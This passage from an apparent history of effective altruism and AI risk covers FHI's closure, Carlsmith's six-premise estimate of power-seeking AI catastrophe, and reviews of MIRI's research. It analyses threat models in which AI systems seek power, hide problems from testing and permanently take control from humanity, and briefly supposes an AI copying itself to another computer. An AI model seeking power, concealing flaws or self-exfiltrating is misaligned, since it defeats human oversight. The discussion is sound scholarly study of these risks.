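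Sandberg also blames the institute. He writes that it did not invest enough in university politics or in relations with its faculty, and that it should have found friendly colleagues to help the two understand each other. It had grown from a handful of researchers to about forty staff without replacing its informal structure in time. He admits that his history is not unbiased. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement gives the same sequence of events, and Ough quotes its complaint of "increasing administrative headwinds" in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Oxford has said much less. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times only that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research, and that the institute had made an important contribution to an emerging field. These accounts suggest that the quarrel was about administration and conduct,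 and none of them shows that the faculty thought the research was wrong.

The Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018, took a more conventional route. It aimed to study unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, and to get other academics to work on them. Many of these questions had received little attention in universities. Philosophers and economists read journals and build their careers on publishing in them, so the institute had good reason to publish there. Vivalt, in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, credits Greaves, the institute's founding director, with building a community of such researchers in its first few years. Open Philanthropy also supported the institute, including with two grants totaling £2,395,000.

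The Global Priorities Institute reports that its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals over seven years and that it held 20 academic workshops. It also trained young economists who went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. Its publications include papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and the *American Economic Review*. Several of the philosophy papers address the problem behind Pascal's mugging, under the name "fanaticism". Fanaticism here is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than the certainty of a modest one. Hayden Wilkinson defended this view in *Ethics* in 2022. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas examined the difficulties each position faces in *Noûs* in 2024, seventeen years after Yudkowsky asked philosophers for help.

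The institute also published criticism of ideas that many of its supporters held. David Thorstad, one of its researchers, argued in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024 against the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion. The institute closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a reason in its own history. Several of its papers were still awaiting publication at the time.

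## Putting a probability on an AI catastrophe

By 2014 a university press had published the argument about AI, but the argument still lacked a probability of catastrophe. Several people in the merged community tried to estimate one, and they disagreed about how to do it and how far to trust the result.

### The case for a rough number

The rationalists stated numbers mainly because people have to act anyway. A donor who gives everything to malaria nets is betting that the money would do less good in AI safety, even if they have never thought about the odds. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, compares the AI debate with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The engineers who warned of disaster had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting with only rough expert judgment to go on.

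Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Two readers might agree that AI poses "a significant risk" without noticing that one takes it to mean 2% and the other 40%.

The usual objection is that a figure such as 5% looks like a measurement but is closer to a feeling. In one blogger's example, a person might give a 98% chance that California will be an American state in 2100, and also a 98% chance that the United States will still exist then. Together, the answers leave no chance that the country survives without California. People can spot this mistake because the two questions are so closely related, but they would probably miss it among a dozen vaguer questions about machines that nobody has built. The computer scientist Boaz Barak would use only phrases such as "extremely likely" or "can't be ruled out" for some claims about the far future.

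A range, such as a 1% to 20% chance of catastrophe, reflects thin evidence more honestly than a single number. Some philosophers think that vague evidence never justifies a more precise estimate. But a funder has to choose a specific amount to spend, and expected deaths are twenty times higher at the top of that range than at the bottom. The amount chosen will favor one end or the other, so the funder might as well say which.

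### When the argument itself may be wrong

Doubt about an argument can move an estimate as well as blur it, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). All three worked at the Oxford institute, and their test case was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. A safety report can only give the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that a reader needs is then:

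P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks a disaster unlikely, and puts that at one in a thousand too:

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

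One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that a paper is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that the top journals get, and plenty of flawed papers don't deserve retraction. One influential safety analysis for an American collider needed about 30 steps to show that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the two-in-a-billion limit. The safety case did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets were. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument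 put the risk even lower.

The remedy is to find a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

For AI, this correction, which allows for model uncertainty, matters most at the extremes. If someone's argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but they think the argument is 80% likely to be sound and would put the risk at 10% without it, their overall estimate should be 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of 5% barely changes, rising to 6%. The formula is a weak check on estimates in the middle of the range, because the reader has to guess what the risk would be if the argument failed, and that guess is about as uncertain as the original estimate.

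### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell worried about overestimates. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticised donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and gave to whatever scored highest. Some of these donors argued that any imaginable chance of preventing human extinction must outweigh every other cause.

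He starts with two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the second. A beer-rating site he describes accounts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary ones at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70, because the imaginary reviews outweigh three real ones but have little effect on an average of 200.

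For charities he uses bell curves. The prior describes how much good actions of this kind usually do, and the estimate comes with a margin of error. Each gets a weight of one divided by its variance, which measures how spread out it is:

adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ estimate variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ estimate variance)

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and someone claims that an action is worth 100. If the claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 200, its variance is 10,000, and the adjusted value is (0 + 0.01) ÷ (1 + 0.0001), or about 0.01. A claim of 10 that is equally rough in proportion to its size has a variance of 100 and an adjusted value of about 0.1. The more extravagant claim gets the lower value, which is how Karnofsky avoids Pascal's mugging. A careful estimate of 100, with a variance of only 1, would have an adjusted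 value of 50.

This adjusts the estimated value of an action, not the probability of an AI catastrophe. It gives a donor reason to be wary when someone multiplies that probability by billions of lives and a guess at how much a grant would help.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that Giving What We Can already made such adjustments informally. He accepted the principle but thought bell curves were wrong for cases like the mugger or the collider. Karnofsky answered that Giving What We Can had published no such adjustments. He also objected that *Probing the Improbable* gives a framework some chance of being wrong and keeps the rest of its result. Even a 99.99% discount leaves a ten-thousandth of the claimed value, and anyone can offset the discount by claiming a larger value.

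Ord has the stronger argument about bell curves. Karnofsky's prior gives an action a probability below one in 10²⁰⁰⁰ of truly being worth 100, and hardly anyone should be that sure in ruling that out. A few efforts, such as the eradication of smallpox, have probably done thousands of times more good than typical ones. But Karnofsky was right that a fixed discount does not protect against a claim of unlimited size, and he thought most of his case would hold under a different curve.

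The choice of prior matters a great deal even for ordinary charities. David Barry, a commenter, took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5% of its kind. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if most such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of up to 10,000, but for $260 if they differ only by a factor of ten. Nobody had the data to tell which spread was right, and there was even less data for work on AI.

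Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the dispute reflected two intellectual traditions. In his view, maximising expected value might be the right goal in theory but a poor method in practice, much as nobody would explain the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. He found the language of expected value "dangerously seductive" because people seem to forget the caveats once the numbers are written down. The existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroids and nuclear war.

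### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky gave a more general account of his approach in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion. A cluster thinker looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of any that seems unreliable, however dramatic its conclusion.

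He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help humanity settle space. In his example, the sequence thinker cuts the estimate for the space charity by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for other reasons. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the imagined benefit was so large that the space charity still comes out ahead. The cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one weak point in the space charity's favour, and chooses the vaccine charity because better-supported points, such as expert opinion and the record of similar charities, outweigh it.

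Karnofsky thought cluster thinking led to better decisions, partly because one bad guess can ruin a long calculation. Robin Hanson had defended cryonics by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions, each of which he thought 50 to 80% likely. If the true probability of just one is one in 100,000, his estimate is too high by a factor of tens of thousands.

But Karnofsky also thought the world needed more sequence thinking, which produces new ideas and lets other people see where to object. He admitted that he had at first dismissed some effective altruists' views on global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, and later found they had done more research than he realised. Cluster thinkers can be maddening to argue with, since they may find no fault in an argument and still give it little weight. Karnofsky advised offering them independent reasons for the same conclusion.

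The cluster method often produces a decision without a probability. Someone using it in 2014 could have funded a little AI research without deciding how likely a catastrophe was.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, is the clearest mixture of the two styles. It breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and assigns each a credence, assuming the earlier premises are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, make plans, and understand what gaining power would involve.

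| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
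| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. On the third, Carlsmith thought developers might train out most power-seeking, and that testing would expose many problems unless a system actively hid them. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the end of human control, and that people would have some chance to react.

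Carlsmith's six premises are sequence thinking, but he also raised doubts typical of a cluster thinker. He wrote that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often for reasons that nobody discussed. Most of the people he talked to about AI were friends and colleagues already worried about it, and he suspected that this had distorted his judgment. He tried to allow for both doubts in his credences, though he could not say exactly how. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave estimates from 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

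Small changes in the credences can produce that sort of revision. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points brings the product to 12%, and lowering each by ten points brings it to 2%. Nobody can defend choosing 40% over 50% for a question like the third, so the final figure is accurate to within a factor of two or three at best.

### What the reviewers thought

Carlsmith shared the work as a public document and asked for comments in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Open Philanthropy also asked for formal reviews, and twelve reviewers let it publish theirs. Some were philosophers, including Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Others worked on AI safety or forecasting. The table compares ten reviewers' credences on the most disputed premises with Carlsmith's.

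| Reviewer | Feasible by 2070 (1) | Safety much harder (3) | Major damage (4) | Loss of control (5) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
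| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The table omits two reviewers. Nate Soares used fewer premises and put the risk above 77%. An anonymous computer scientist put it below 0.001%, but may have misread a premise. Across all the reviewers, the highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest.

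Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but they disagreed about nearly every premise. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, but thought they would almost certainly do great damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer expected someone to build them, but thought that people would correct them in time. New evidence that powerful AI was close should therefore have alarmed Wallace far more than the engineer. The best argument for Carlsmith's format is that it revealed this disagreement, which their final estimates alone would have hidden.

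The spread also makes it hard to say what the group thought. The median of the twelve estimates is just under 3%, but the average is about 17% because three high estimates account for most of the total. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so neither number is a representative measure of expert opinion.

### Soares and the multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he took a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix and gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Most of the remaining 23% came from the chance that powerful AI would take longer than he expected.

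Their main disagreement was about how suddenly AI would become dangerous. Soares thought that a system able to design microscopic machines could kill everyone, and that building such machines depended mostly on the quality of thought. He argued that a design that was 90% finished would not produce machines that worked 90% as well. Carlsmith answered that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved for years. But he was more convinced by Soares's point that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't. If AI crosses a gap like that quickly, there may be no trillion-dollar accident to serve as a warning.

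Soares also objected to the form of Carlsmith's argument, which lists things that all have to happen for a catastrophe, so each new item lowers the estimated risk. Soares thought it more natural to list the things that have to go right for humanity to survive. Someone who gives 80% to each of five conditions gets a 33% chance of catastrophe if they are conditions for catastrophe, and a 67% chance if they are conditions for survival. A person who is reluctant to go above 80% on anything can therefore reach either answer by choosing the list.

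Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. That alone does not refute a 2% forecast, but the method had a clear weakness, because a candidate strong enough to survive three stages is likely to survive the fourth.

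A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are six premises, and the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In a dangerous world each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and in a safe world each has a 10% chance. Before we know which world we are in, every premise has a probability of 50%. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives:

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

The correct calculation works out each world separately:

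0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

The naive answer is too low by a factor of 17. To get the right answer by multiplying, we have to update the probability of each premise on the earlier ones being true. If the first premise is true, we are probably in the dangerous world, so the probability of the second rises from 50% to 82%. If the second is also true, the probability of the third rises to about 89%.

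Carlsmith's credence in each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so multiplying them is valid. But someone who writes down "40%" for the fifth premise may not really imagine a world in which the first four have come true. Carlsmith concedes this, and also that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises, which he thought might add a percentage point or two. He tried shorter versions of the argument and versions that estimated the chance of survival, and again got a risk of about 5%. He did not think this check proved much, because he was already used to his original numbers.

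He also had a good answer to the charge. Some events do require many things to happen, and using fewer premises can hide necessary conditions. A bias in one method also doesn't mean that another is better. The practical test is to estimate the total directly as well and look into any gap. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, yet he gave 65% overall. We would expect a gap in that direction if Kokotajlo thought the premises missed some routes to disaster, or if he distrusted the multiplication.

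### The community's unwritten rules

Probability estimates like Carlsmith's became normal in the merged community. Scott Alexander's slogan was that if something is worth doing, it is worth doing with made-up statistics. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and William MacAskill put the chance of permanent technological stagnation at about one in three. Few effective altruists took a single model's output literally, but the community let rough probabilities affect where money went, even on speculative questions.

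They also had an unwritten rule for when to stop following an argument. If it was speculative and implied that everyone should drop everything else for it, they tended to assume it contained a mistake. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy described the problem as a train to Crazy Town. A passenger boards because they want to help people cheaply, then accepts that future people matter and that there may be vast numbers of them. Most people get off within the next few stops, before they are using an unusual decision theory to try to improve the lives of infinitely many aliens.

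This is close to Karnofsky's limit on shaky arguments, and expected value alone can't justify it. Suppose researchers caught an AI system copying itself to another computer. Many effective altruists would then be more willing to spend everything on AI safety because they had better evidence, even if the incident also showed that their chance of success had fallen.

The rule is sensible for people who know that their reasoning gets less reliable the further it moves from anything they can observe. But nobody has said exactly when to stop following an argument, and friends who reason together will probably stop at the same point. In 2010, most outsiders thought the AI claim itself was well past the point where a sensible person would have stopped. Inside the merged community it seemed moderate, partly because people there compared it with stranger ideas.

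### "Nontrivial" probabilities

In 2025 David Thorstad criticised people who argue from a "nontrivial probability" of catastrophe. They claim only that the chance of disaster, perhaps 1%, is too large to ignore, not that disaster is likely. The case for action depends entirely on that 1%, so the figure needs evidence, even though it sounds modest and denying it seems to require extraordinary confidence. Being unable to rule something out does not make it 1% likely, because there are far more than a hundred mutually exclusive ways the century could go that nobody can rule out, and they cannot all have a 1% chance.

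Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis as a premise, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. More resources might be useful for almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that an AI system would try to take control from humanity. In his review of Carlsmith, Thorstad also asked for a more positive argument on this point.

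*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. But Thorstad disputes that those claims have enough support.

The best reply uses Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula. Thorstad puts the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Suppose a reader finds his reasoning persuasive but allows a 1% chance that it is badly wrong, and would put the risk at 5% in that case. The reader's overall estimate is then at least 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, which is 2,500 times Thorstad's. To stay near one in five million, the reader has to be almost certain of a philosophical argument about machines that did not yet exist, and philosophers' arguments fail far too often to justify that certainty.

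Thorstad could answer that the 5% is another unsupported number, and that the same trick would make any imaginable disaster look serious. Ord and colleagues considered a version of this worry, in which dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They replied that nobody knows of a mechanism, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. The AI argument describes a mechanism, and several careful reviewers gave its main steps substantial credence. That is enough to reject one in five million, but not to justify 5%, and 0.05% is still a hundred times lower than Carlsmith's original figure.

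## Checking the work: commenters, referees and a funder's reviewers

Few readers could check every step behind Carlsmith's 5%, and fewer still could follow MIRI's mathematics. Most had to trust that someone competent had looked for mistakes. Journals use referees for this and forums rely on commenters. In 2016, a foundation deciding how much money to give MIRI used reviewers in a process that fell between the two.

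### From submission to publication

An author sends a manuscript to one journal at a time. An editor who thinks it worth reviewing looks for specialists to read it, typically at least two people with doctorates and publications on the subject. In single-anonymous review, the referees know the author's name, but the author does not know theirs. Double-anonymous review also hides the author's name from the referees, and triple-anonymous review hides it from the editors as well.

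Each referee writes a report on whether the argument works, adds anything and takes account of earlier research. The referee also recommends acceptance, rejection or revision. Most accepted papers go through revision first. The author changes the manuscript and answers the reports, and the editor may send the revised version back to the same referees. This can go on for several rounds before the editor decides.

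In June 2023 Thorstad compared this procedure with the way effective altruists check their work. Journals are supposed to be independent of the views they publish, whereas LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum belong to communities with strong opinions on the subject. Forum comments come after publication, so they can't stop a bad piece from appearing, and the author doesn't have to revise it in response. Few commenters have spent years on the topic. Those who write under their own names may also want a job or a grant from the people they are criticising.

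Thorstad thought the reviews that Open Philanthropy commissioned had some of the same faults. The foundation tended to tell authors who their reviewers were, and he had never heard of it scrapping a report because of bad reviews. Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, commented on a document that was already public. Thorstad made these points on a blog, and admitted that he spent about four hours on a post, compared with about four months on a paper.

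### What citations can show

Thorstad's evidence that review works comes mainly from two studies by economists. Li and Agha (2015) looked at projects that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2005. Projects that reviewers had scored more highly produced more publications and citations. This was a fairly hard test, because the comparison left out the proposals that reviewers liked least, which were never funded. Card and DellaVigna (2020) followed papers submitted to four leading economics journals. The more strongly the referees recommended a paper, the more citations it tended to receive.

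So referees are better than chance at picking out work that other researchers will use. But citations can't show that the work is correct, because researchers cite mistaken papers to refute them and may hardly cite sound papers on neglected subjects. Referees also share the tastes of their profession with the authors who cite papers. If a profession undervalues a topic, its referees will rate papers on it poorly and its members will rarely cite them, so the referees will appear to have judged well. This seriously limits the use of citations to check referees' judgments on AI risk, which very few academics studied before 2014.

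Neither study measures how many errors referees catch. To support the claim that review improves papers, Thorstad cites a survey by Mark Ware in which 89% of researchers said it had improved their most recent article. They are probably right about the presentation, but they can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

### The case for open comment

Open comment is much faster than journal review. A reader can point out a mistake on the day a post appears, and the author can answer that evening. The objection also stays where later readers will see it. Journals usually keep referees' reports private, so outsiders don't learn why a journal rejected a paper, and the author can send the same manuscript elsewhere. The public knows why Schwarz, as a referee, objected to functional decision theory only because he published his reasons.

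Forums also get criticism from people no editor would have thought to ask. This is useful when a claim spans several fields, like the one about AI, because a philosopher and a programmer will notice different gaps.

However, nobody has to comment on a post, whereas a journal article has had at least two readers who agreed to go through it carefully. A technical post with no objections under it may be correct, or it may have been too long for anyone to finish.

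### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

In 2012 LessWrong's users faced a long public attack on Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. GiveWell (2010) had regretted in a blog post that many people laughed off the risks of AI, but did not consider the institute a strong choice for donors.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he still would not recommend the institute. He showed Muehlhauser a draft, then posted the critique only on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it.

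Karnofsky thought that even an AI designed to be "Friendly" would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument from the institute that its system's goals were safe. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched on an all-powerful system, because the outcome would depend on a theory that nobody had tested. He admitted that he had no tight argument for that figure. But the institute could not easily dismiss the worry, because it also believed that a small error in the goals could be fatal.

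Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a good route and displays it, and the driver can ignore it. An agent makes the same kind of calculation and then carries out the best action itself. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that advanced AI could too, and that people could then use it to help them design a safe agent. He thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

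Karnofsky was advising donors, so he also discussed the institute's staff, which a journal referee would have had no reason to do. Somebody had stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He saw few impressive endorsements, and little sign that the institute set itself tests it could fail. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, and pointed him to the Sequences as evidence. He had read and enjoyed most of them, but thought they were no better evidence of Yudkowsky's rationality than good essays on basketball would be of the writer's skill on the court.

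### The replies

Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not clearly answered in anything the institute had published. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he listed recent improvements, some made before he was hired in September 2011. One was that several people now checked the bank accounts regularly. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded.

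Other commenters attacked the idea of tool AI. One pointed out that people might follow a long, complicated plan without understanding it, and so hand over control of the world. Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but thought getting the underlying mathematics right would be nearly as hard for either.

A system administrator objected, more practically, that people turn tools into agents to save themselves trouble. The administrator would write a program to answer some question and, once the answers were reliable, let the program act on them without asking. Karnofsky had considered a version of this in his post, in which programmers build agents to gain power before their rivals do, and replied that anyone that reckless would probably ignore the institute's safety theory too. This is a good argument against relying on the theory, but it doesn't make the agents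 less dangerous. It also doesn't apply to the administrator, who was careful and just wanted to get through the work.

The discussion became so long that a LessWrong user proposed, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, giving each objection its own thread. By September Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both published full replies. They said that working out whether tools were safer was part of the institute's job, and that the institute had not committed to one kind of AI. Karnofsky answered that a broader mission called for a more impressive organisation. Donors can judge a group with a narrow task by its results, but they have to trust the people in a group that offers to do whatever might help. Wei Dai asked him what sort of organisation would meet his standard, and how likely one was to come into existence within ten years if donors withheld their money.

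The critique led the institute's leaders to admit faults in public and made them defend an assumption that, as far as Karnofsky could find, they had never argued for. It didn't settle whether tool AI would be safe. One commenter suggested that the institute state its position on tools and agents as a theorem and have mathematicians and computer scientists review it.

### Twelve reviewers for MIRI

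By 2016 the institute had become MIRI and was doing mainly mathematical research. Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know whether that research was any good. Beckstead led the review. In 2013 he had advised readers to consult people whose competence outsiders would recognise, and much of the review followed that advice.

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months, chosen partly to show what its newer staff could do. Four of the foundation's technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed four of the papers, with two advisers reading each. Their main task was to judge how much such work could reduce the risk from AI. Eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, assessed the same four papers for originality, correctness and difficulty.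 The fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the foundation, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme.

Like journal referees, the outside reviewers were specialists whose names were not made public. They couldn't stop MIRI from publishing, but their opinions could affect its funding. Open Philanthropy released the outside reviews of the three finished papers, and most of the advisers' reviews of them, as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

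A program that rewrites itself might first check a proof that the new version is safe. Kurt Gödel's theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The program therefore can't use its own logic to prove that every proof in that logic is reliable. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a partial solution in which each version starts from slightly stronger assumptions than its successor. For example, a program whose assumptions allow ten rounds of checking can approve a successor whose assumptions allow nine.

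The outside reviewer thought the paper exceptionally well written and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project straight away. Nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself. One of the two advisers called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. Both advisers doubted that it mattered much for safety, because they did not expect practical AI systems to reason by proving theorems.

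**Probabilities for mathematics.** Mathematics determines the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi, so standard probability theory gives the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of 0 or 1. For someone who can't compute the digit, one in ten is a more sensible probability. MIRI's paper on "inductive coherence" described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved statements and makes them fit together logically in the long run.

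One outside reviewer pointed out that the running time of an algorithm in one MIRI paper grew doubly exponentially. If a task of size *n* takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, size 5 takes about four billion steps and size 10 takes about 10³⁰⁸, which no computer could finish. The reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". This remark came with a warning to take it with a huge grain of salt. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that the existing ideal methods could not be computed at all, so even an impossibly slow algorithm was progress.

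The last of the three papers was about a forecaster who predicts the results of computations and sees the answers only after delays that can grow without limit. If the delay for the *n*th answer is e*ⁿ* steps, only about six answers have arrived after a thousand steps. MIRI showed that, under strong assumptions, the forecaster can still eventually match the best available predictor.

An outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem, and thought they could probably be fixed with considerable effort. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. But when the reviewer asked why MIRI had ignored a simpler standard method, Soares pointed to an example in the paper where that method fails.

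The two outside reviewers of this paper disagreed too. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus another month or two to write up a correct proof. One of them knew of no other work on unbounded delays, while the other named earlier papers that covered them. Both knew the field, but a journal editor who asked only one would have formed a different view of the paper depending on which one it was.

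### Predicting the verdict

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict how they would turn out. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with what they wrote.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that approve successors | 25% | 65% | 10% | New and difficult, but untried in practice |
| Probabilities for mathematics | 20% | 60% | 20% | Seems correct, not very interesting |
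| Learning from late results | 35% | 57% | 8% | Adds little, and the proofs need work |

Soares was too pessimistic about the first paper and about right on the second. He had also written that he would be surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer did.

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time to learn why the problems mattered. If that is true, a negative verdict is only weak evidence against the work's value. For example, if reviewers had an 80% chance of being unimpressed by valuable work and a 95% chance of being unimpressed by worthless work, someone who had put the probability that MIRI's work was valuable at 50% should lower it only to about 46%.

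Any research group could make this excuse, so MIRI deserves credit for giving the warning before the verdicts. The excuse fits the fact that some advisers had to guess why MIRI cared about a problem. But it doesn't explain the gaps in the proof, which someone with no interest in AI risk could have found.

People later argued on the Effective Altruism Forum about the selection of papers. A MIRI employee complained that the foundation had left out the only paper MIRI sent that was written for academic readers. Soares had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a good review. A critic replied that outsiders mainly doubted whether MIRI's work was technically good, so MIRI had made a surprising mistake by submitting papers that weren't its most impressive.

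### What the foundation did with the reviews

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its research had little potential compared with other work on AI safety. After talking to its advisers, the funder compared all the work under review with what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to powerful AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic adviser.

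The foundation decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far. Staff at the foundation thought they could have defended any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

The foundation's reasons for giving anything had little to do with the quality of the papers. MIRI had worked on the risk when almost nobody else did, and as early as 2001 it had described in detail the problem of giving an AI the right goals. It might also draw more researchers into the field. Its staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and the foundation thought it should pay for some of that. There was also a chance that the reviewers were wrong, and if so, other funders were unlikely to step in. These are sensible reasons for a funder, though a journal editor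 could not accept a weak proof because of them.

The foundation also listed drawbacks. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that colleagues would associate them with MIRI if they worked on it.

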